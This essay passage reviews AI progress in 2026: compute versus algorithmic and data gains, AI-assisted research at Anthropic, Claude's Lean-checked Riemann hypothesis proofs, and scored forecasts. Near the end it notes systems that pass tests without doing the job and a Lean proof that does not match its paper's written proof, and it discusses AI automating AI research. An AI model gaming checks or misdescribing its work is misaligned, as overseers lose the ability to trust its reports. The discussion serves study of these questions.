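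They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted a combined factor of 2.6. The first two ideas, which both help more at larger scale, therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. For someone training with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all the ideas together might give a 20-fold gain.

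This also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on which model is used for comparison. In a "mixture of experts", only part of the network works on each token, which saves about half the compute at any size. If a company trains a larger model of this kind every year without inventing anything new, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

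The extrapolation is long because the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 level. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But they observed the gap widening with scale in the experiments themselves.

### Better data and the estimates of 2026

Most of these studies attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to algorithms, but some of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model recipes and yearly data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were training a separate program to predict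 which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han think work on the models mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Long training runs on many chips tend to break down. Compute-equivalent gain can't measure this kind of contribution, because if the old recipe fails at large scale, no amount of extra compute would make it match the new one.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their main comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% on a broad exam, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 factors of ten. Each factor of ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), so scaling predicts a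 rise of 2.9. The actual rise was 2.5. Methods shared across the field added 0.7 and the companies' own methods added 0.3. Model-specific differences subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

That calculation relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, scaling contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still the largest share. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they left out all such estimates. A bigger limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, where much of the recent progress has been.

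*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of the rate for all kinds of training.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same period, rebuilt from experiments | about 2.1 times |
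| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | about 6 times |
| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including RL | about 10 times (80% interval: 2 to 50) |

The estimates measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but no single one is enough to rely on. Compute probably accounts for more than half of the progress in pre-training up to about 2024, but the period since then looks different. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

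### Where the transformer came from

The transformer came out of work on machine translation. An LSTM has to process one word before it starts the next, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Translation researchers had already added "attention", which lets a network draw on any word in the sentence by taking a weighted average. In 2017 a team at Google removed the word-by-word processing and kept the attention. According to an early measurement cited by Ho and colleagues, the transformer matched a 2014 system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute.

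The word "attention" comes from psychology, but McDermott would have called it a wishful mnemonic. The team judged the design by how well it translated and how fast it trained, not by how closely it matched human readers. They developed it by trial, with at most a loose analogy to the mind. Still, the design was a new idea that more compute alone would not have produced.

### Rewards, dopamine and checkable tasks

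Reinforcement learning owes more to the study of minds. Psychologists had long studied how animals learn from reward, and Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on that work when they developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. The method uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. In Sutton's example, a founder gets a first big customer and now thinks success is more likely.

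As Transformer points out, they described this mathematically years before anyone connected it with the brain's dopamine system. Neuroscientists later found that some dopamine cells fire in a pattern that resembles the method's error signal. So psychology helped AI researchers, who then helped neuroscientists. This is good evidence for Marcus's view that researchers in these fields should talk to each other, but weaker evidence that they must understand the brain first, since the algorithm came before the discovery about dopamine.

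In one common version of RL on checkable tasks, which doesn't use temporal-difference learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

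The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and large-scale pre-training produces one. Epoch AI thinks this kind of training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. It also lists an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute, though they cost more to run. People had the idea of learning from reward decades before they had a network that could use it on mathematical proofs. Neither method came from a worked-out theory of thinking, although one drew on a theory of learning.

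### Hooker and the falling return on compute

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the return on training compute is falling. She pointed out that small new models often beat much larger old ones, so size has become a poor guide to ability.

The trend is real. Among major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model able to pass a modest threshold on their exam came to need 50 times less compute. According to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. (Prices exaggerate the effect of ideas, since, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, they also fall when hardware gets cheaper or developers spend more on training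 to save on use.)

But many small models are good because they learned from large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. And a method that makes a small model better usually makes a large one better too, so a company at the frontier still has a reason to combine better methods with larger models. Falling returns are also not new, because the scaling law has always implied that each equal improvement takes more compute than the last. Hooker's argument is strong against relying on size alone, but it doesn't show that the best models could have been as good without being large.

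### Data, power and money

Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 100. Power is also a limit. In one forecast, the leading models of 2028 to 2030 train on systems that draw two gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and pre-training slows after that unless AI companies earn about a trillion dollars a year. The supply of data will run out between 2028 and 2031, according to the forum post that introduces Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

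Genewein and colleagues reply that even if spending stopped growing, hardware would still get about 1.5 times cheaper each year and algorithms about three times more efficient. They round the combined effect down to a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed task, so a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers objections such as the need for millions of examples of every job, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

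The reply about money depends on efficiency continuing to improve whatever happens to compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it may not, because a limit on compute would also limit how much the best ideas help. The limit would make those ideas harder to recognise too, since a method that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

### Could AI find the missing ideas?

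Sutskever and Hassabis think something may still be missing, but AI could find it instead of people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also said that Claude took part in about 90% of its employees' work, so most of what Claude does is still help with projects that people lead.

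Anthropic got the estimate by having its own models rate the work. This covers far more work than people could read, but the raters may share Claude's blind spots or apply too loose a standard for what counts as leading. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised another problem with the percentage, which is that AI changes which work a company does. If agents run a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude's share rises even if the company learns little from them.

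Outsiders can't easily check such figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that the public evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The 26% figure comes from a different method but also needs outside scrutiny.

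AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate of the required speed-up is much higher.

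Finding the missing ideas depends more on the kind of work than on the amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a set task, designing an approach, and deciding which problems are worth working on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against the human choice rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Claude's research judgement therefore improved substantially, but choosing the next step in a project is easier than coming up with an idea like the transformer.

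AI researchers would also face the compute limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of how the quality of algorithms, A, combines with training compute, T. In the usual one, capability is A × T, so making A a hundred times better makes the system a hundred times more capable. In the other, an extreme case, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If A starts at 10 and T is 100, the same hundredfold improvement makes the system only ten times more capable unless compute also increases. The real relationship is probably somewhere between the two.

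*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests ways around the limit, such as cheaper experiments, better extrapolation from small ones, and approaches that need less compute. It also warns that past estimates of what research effort achieves may include gains that came from more compute, because they cover years when compute was growing quickly. Better data may be easier for AI to find than a new architecture. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements in data just by trying them and seeing how the model performs.

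### Who would get the credit?

If a scaled-up Claude discovered the better way of learning that Sutskever is looking for, Amodei could correctly say that scaling was enough, because people only had to keep adding compute and the system found the new method. Sutskever could also correctly say that the old method needed replacing. If scaling means adding compute while leaving methods broadly unchanged, scaling alone would not have produced the human-level system, but it would have been a good way to get there.

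How the AI found the method would also matter. If it tried a million variants and kept the one that scored best, nobody would have needed to understand learning, and the discovery would resemble how people arrived at the transformer. If it first worked out why people generalise so well from so little, the critics would be right that an explanation of learning was necessary, even though no person supplied it.

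## What AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI finding something that people had looked for and missed. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems. When the best-known proof appeared, nobody could explain the argument, but within a day mathematicians were sure it was correct, because programs had checked every step.

### What Lean checks

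Mathematicians repeatedly check a long proof, but a tiny error can still invalidate it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, does much of this checking for them. A proof assistant combines a programming language for writing mathematics with a program that checks it.

To prove in Lean that two even numbers add up to an even number, the author first has to define "even", for example as equal to k + k for some whole number k. If one number is j + j and the other is k + k, their sum is (j + k) + (j + k), which has the same form. A textbook proof would end there. Lean also requires the rule for regrouping the terms, though automatic tools usually fill in such steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The check is the same whether a person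 or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, they did this before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes adding the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library.

### Two-thirds of the zeros

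The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,630. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … and is extended to values of s with a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, Riemann expected every s at which the function is zero to have a real part of exactly 1/2, so these zeros would all lie on one vertical line on a graph.

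By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are on the critical line. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, copies of the model that worked on separate parts of the task. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The whole effort produced 31 million tokens, about as many words as 200 long books.

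Claude combined recent papers on the spacing of the zeros with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It built a quadratic form, an expression that is positive in some directions of a space and negative in others. Zeros on the line account for positive directions and zeros off the line for negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that gets a count from averages. In a simple inequality of this sort, if a list of numbers has a positive sum T and their squares add up to S, at least T<sup>2</sup>/S of the numbers must be positive. For 3, 3, 3 and −1, T is 8 and S is 28, so T<sup>2</sup>/S is about 2.3 and at least three of the numbers must be positive. Arguments of this kind can show that many zeros are on the line without locating any of them.

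In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. He saw no way to get from there to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect one either. Even proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a sparse set of exceptions could still make up 0% of them.

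### The proof of 20 November

Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version for a larger family of functions. He had found it with Claude by a different route. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had padded it as a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

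Alpöge did much more than encourage Claude. The proof derives from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if someone can build one that is zero ten times over at every point they want to count, there can be at most ten such points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where something could take their place, and he and Claude arrived at a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from an advanced part of number theory in which he says he has little expertise. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which would be a thousand links for a sum over the numbers up to a million. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

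The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

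On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It came in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks too.

### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that set out to prove the generalized hypothesis. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for 12 years. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months. Masullo was going to spend a year at Stanford polishing it before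 anyone announced it, but Alpöge's announcement changed that plan.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. By 30 November, McBurnett writes, about ninety people and their coding agents had translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of those may be easy to repair. The more serious finding was that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis itself. Masullo also says the manuscript is far from ready. At the end of November it was an unfinished draft, and nobody had shown how to fill the gap.

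Newspapers presented the two announcements as a contest between people and machines. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), called this a false dichotomy and said he would not have chosen this manuscript to represent the human side. He is right that one unfinished draft is very little evidence about what people can do without AI. But the episode is a reminder that an author can understand an argument in detail and still be wrong about whether it works.

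### Was it brute search?

If brute search means trying possibilities blindly until one passes the checker, it can't explain these results. If each step of a proof had only about 38 options, like a move in chess, there would be about 10<sup>158</sup> different proofs of 100 steps, and even the compact edition of the Riemann proof has 76,000 lines. Claude had only 650 failed ideas. Something had to select the few ideas worth trying, which is what Shannon wanted his "Type B" chess program to do. Claude acquired in training the kind of selector that chess programmers gave up on writing by hand.

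Trial and error still mattered a great deal. Claude and its sub-agents could succeed despite being wrong often because they could test so many ideas so quickly, and the reinforcement learning that produces such models is itself trial and error. Much human research also combines trained judgement with many failed attempts, though people can't make as many attempts in a day and a half.

Expert guidance doesn't explain all the proofs either. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude received no expert guidance on the August result until it had finished. An expert may have been necessary for the Riemann hypothesis itself, but nobody has published an attempt to reach the same proof without one.

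A more reasonable suspicion is that AI companies report the famous problems that suit their systems and keep quiet about the rest. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. He says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody picked it afterwards for being easy for AI. That is a good answer for this problem, but it doesn't tell us how often AI succeeds on problems of similar difficulty.

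### Does Claude have the concepts?

The evidence about Claude comes from what it produced, whereas researchers could look inside the Othello network for a representation of the board. If machine understanding means applying concepts correctly in new situations, an open problem is about as new as a situation can be, because no training text contained the answer. In August, Claude combined results that specialists knew but had not put together in this way. In November, it worked fluently in a field its human partner hadn't mastered. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, took the August result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

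The length of the first Riemann proof counts against this, since an author who understood the argument well would presumably not need 17 million lines. Alpöge said that most of it was probably unnecessary. But Claude also helped to cut the proof to about 1/230 of its original length within five days. Line counts are only a rough guide, because the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact edition of the same proof.

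The shortening then almost stopped. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that people merged more than 2,000 further changes by the morning of 27 November, but the number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who had been working on a shorter version himself, thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger step. Alpöge thinks a proof this difficult means that mathematicians don't yet have the right concepts for the subject as a whole. If he is right, Claude is very good at using the concepts people already had, but neither Claude nor anyone else has yet found the ones that would make the theorem look simple.

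### Do people understand the proof?

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard had published the four questions that the Lean community used to certify the proof, so he was not questioning whether it was correct.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this lack of understanding means the job isn't finished. They made the argument in *After Math* (2026), after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously long logical proof without first understanding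 why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. The philosophers conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer but not a solution. They compare it to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

They also think the reverse failure is at least as serious, because an inspiring argument with gaps can stop a field from progressing when others can't tell what has been proved. Masullo's manuscript is the closer of the two to this case.

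De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply their view to the Riemann hypothesis. They add that a traditional proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it themselves. That advantage is real, but smaller than it sounds. Anyone with enough computing power can run the Lean checks, and dozens of people did, though they had to trust the software. Mathematicians already accept some results on trust, too. A commenter on Calegari's blog mentions the classification of finite simple groups, whose full proof nobody understands. (In that case, at least, different people understood different parts.)

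"Empty" is too strong a word for the Riemann proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands why. The philosophers have a better argument about what mathematicians want from a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, says that a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether to award the money. Its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

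Conrad told the *New York Times* it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed. He argued that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but an author can now have a correct proof without understanding it, and throwing that proof away would help nobody.

Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, calls that work digestion. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from most to least digested, with a readable proof about idealised fluids first and the Riemann proof last. In a lecture that summer, he had asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". On 3 September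 Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already calculate fluid flow well enough for practical purposes, so much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it.

People quickly began working to understand the Riemann proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves, and shows which parts come from the Lean code. McBurnett lists later efforts, including Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shorter proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which states exactly which steps it assumes without proof. The company Axiom has extended the method to whole families of number fields, though its results so far depend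 on three published theorems being correct. By the end of November, people could follow the overall route and were starting to use it, but they still lacked a complete proof they could read from beginning to end.

### Work that nobody can check mechanically

The Lean kernel checks proofs quickly and about as reliably as people know how to. Few other subjects have a test that is both this fast and this reliable. Programmers can test software quickly, but a program can pass every test and still fail in use. Drug trials take years. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That seems likely where tests are quick and hard to fool, and less likely where a system can pass the test without doing the job.

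The same models do worse at mathematical work that no program can check, such as explaining a proof. McBurnett reports Tao's view that AI's record on exposition is "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. An explanation can even describe a different proof from the one that was checked. Torres notes that in October three researchers showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not correspond to the paper's written proof. The Lean check could not reveal this, because it applied only to the formal proof.

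There are some signs that skill carries over. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it moved to a related question that experts found worthwhile. It did this without direction from a checker, although the question came with a number to beat. The readers who found problems in Masullo's manuscript used AI models. This is weaker evidence, because it is easier to verify that a statement is false than that an explanation is clear.

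Marcus questions whether success in the ARC games extends to open-ended, real-world tasks. The same doubt applies to these results, because a theorem in Lean is neither open-ended nor about the real world. Explaining a proof would be a fairer test. If mathematicians who had read only an AI's explanation of the Riemann proof could use the proof's method on a new problem, the AI would have done something useful that Lean can't certify.

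## How each side's predictions have held up

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of AI because people had named it in advance. People on both sides of the scaling dispute have also made predictions with dates, some of which have passed. The table lists the simplest cases. The first two come from Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Amodei's comes from his February 2026 interview with Patel, and the last two come from Marcus's *Review of past predictions*.

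| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong | In 2022 people and software still complemented each other |
| Sam Altman, 2021 | Computers that can "think", "read legal documents" and "give medical advice" | Within a few years | Partly right | Chatbots do the last two; the first has no agreed test |
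| Dario Amodei, 2023 | In an hour's talk, AI is hard to tell from a well-educated person | 2026 | Right | Patel, who had asked the question, agreed |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Wrong | Opus 4.5 scored 38% on ARC's second version, and the average person 60% |
| Gary Marcus, for 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | End of 2025 | Right | Amodei said two months later that AI wasn't there yet |

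Patel accepted that Amodei had been right in forecasting that AI would converse well, but he had expected a machine that talked so well to automate much of white-collar work, and that had not happened.

### Marcus and the wall

In the 2022 essay, Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He cited research in which bigger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 continued a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice by having the person drink it and die. Another example was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game whose dungeon players can't memorise because it is new every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by three to one.

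If Marcus's essay claimed that progress in reasoning would stall, it was wrong. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and learned the unexplained games in ARC's third version, and neither could be done by memorisation. But Marcus wrote "may" and "perhaps", and the scaling law had always implied diminishing returns, so his claim, read literally, could hardly be disproved. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, which is a different claim and still open. He was partly right about size, since recent gains have come less from bigger models than earlier gains did.

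Marcus also makes yearly forecasts and grades them. He counted all seven of his main forecasts for 2024 as more or less right. Among other things, he had predicted that there would be no massive advance, with GPT-5 either not appearing or disappointing, and that nobody would find a robust cure for hallucinations. He admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. For 2025 he made 25 forecasts, sorted by confidence. He says in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of the 17 he was most confident about came true.

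That count may well be accurate, but it's less impressive than it sounds. Six of the 17 predictions are about profits, regulation, lawsuits, electricity and OpenAI's habit of announcing products early. In several others, he predicted that a familiar problem would continue. His forecast that agents would be unreliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases", was riskier, though the exception could be read to include programming, where agents were improving fastest.

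For 2026 he again predicted no AGI, and he extended the prediction to 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, the prediction for this year looks likely to be right. He expected this year's forecasts to do worse than last year's because the field had become more open to new ideas.

### Code and geniuses

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Even at Anthropic the forecast seems to have come true late, since Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued seven months afterwards that it still hadn't. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was putting the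 company's share at "pretty much 100%". (A later headline in The Next Web said 80%, so the two figures may count different things.)

Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places". But he called lines of code a very weak measure, and estimated that AI coding tools were making work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. So AI could write nearly all of a company's code and make the company only modestly faster. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but finished about 20% less.

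At the same March 2025 event, Amodei predicted with 70% to 80% confidence that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years, which meant March 2029 at the latest. Eleven months later, he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive in one to three years. The latest date was almost the same, and he was, if anything, less confident. His earlier hunch had been 2026, or maybe 2027.

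This forecast is still open, but it is specific enough to check. He predicted models that would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. Current models arguably meet the first condition in mathematics. Epoch AI's trial on its own work suggests they don't yet meet the second, since none of the six models reached the standard for an employee.

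### Kokotajlo's moving median

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has published the most detailed forecasts of fast progress. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast in story form. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the story could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge.

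That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and describes AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. Its co-author Eli Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when they began writing, its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. But one of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast.

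Kokotajlo's group now forecasts a more exact milestone, the "Automated Coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that it has since moved slightly earlier. News reports have sometimes treated the group's revisions as a retreat or a scandal, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, say the coverage contains substantial errors. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, as long as the old version stays on the record and is scored too. On the evidence so far, progress is behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, and the Automated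 Coder forecast is unresolved.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. A two-year scorecard marks its forecast of AGI by 2027 as open. It marks as wrong the forecast that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The scorecard's author also thought that nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish, but that was before Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function.

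### How biological anchors turned compute into a date

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her model depends on how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast the available computation grows, after allowing for better algorithms that get more out of each operation.

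Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extravagant counted the computation done by all animal brains in the history of evolution. The rest is simple. If F is the computation needed, C is the computation available now and g is the yearly growth factor, then

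years to wait = log(F/C) / log(g)

Training GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020. If AGI needed 10<sup>35</sup>, a trillion times more, and effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level would take about 22 years. The full model assigned probabilities to many possible values for the number of operations needed, and its median date for AGI was in the 2050s.

Alexander reviewed the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's model and a 2023 update with figures from Epoch AI. (The first entry under "Assumed" is what the other two imply.)

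| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

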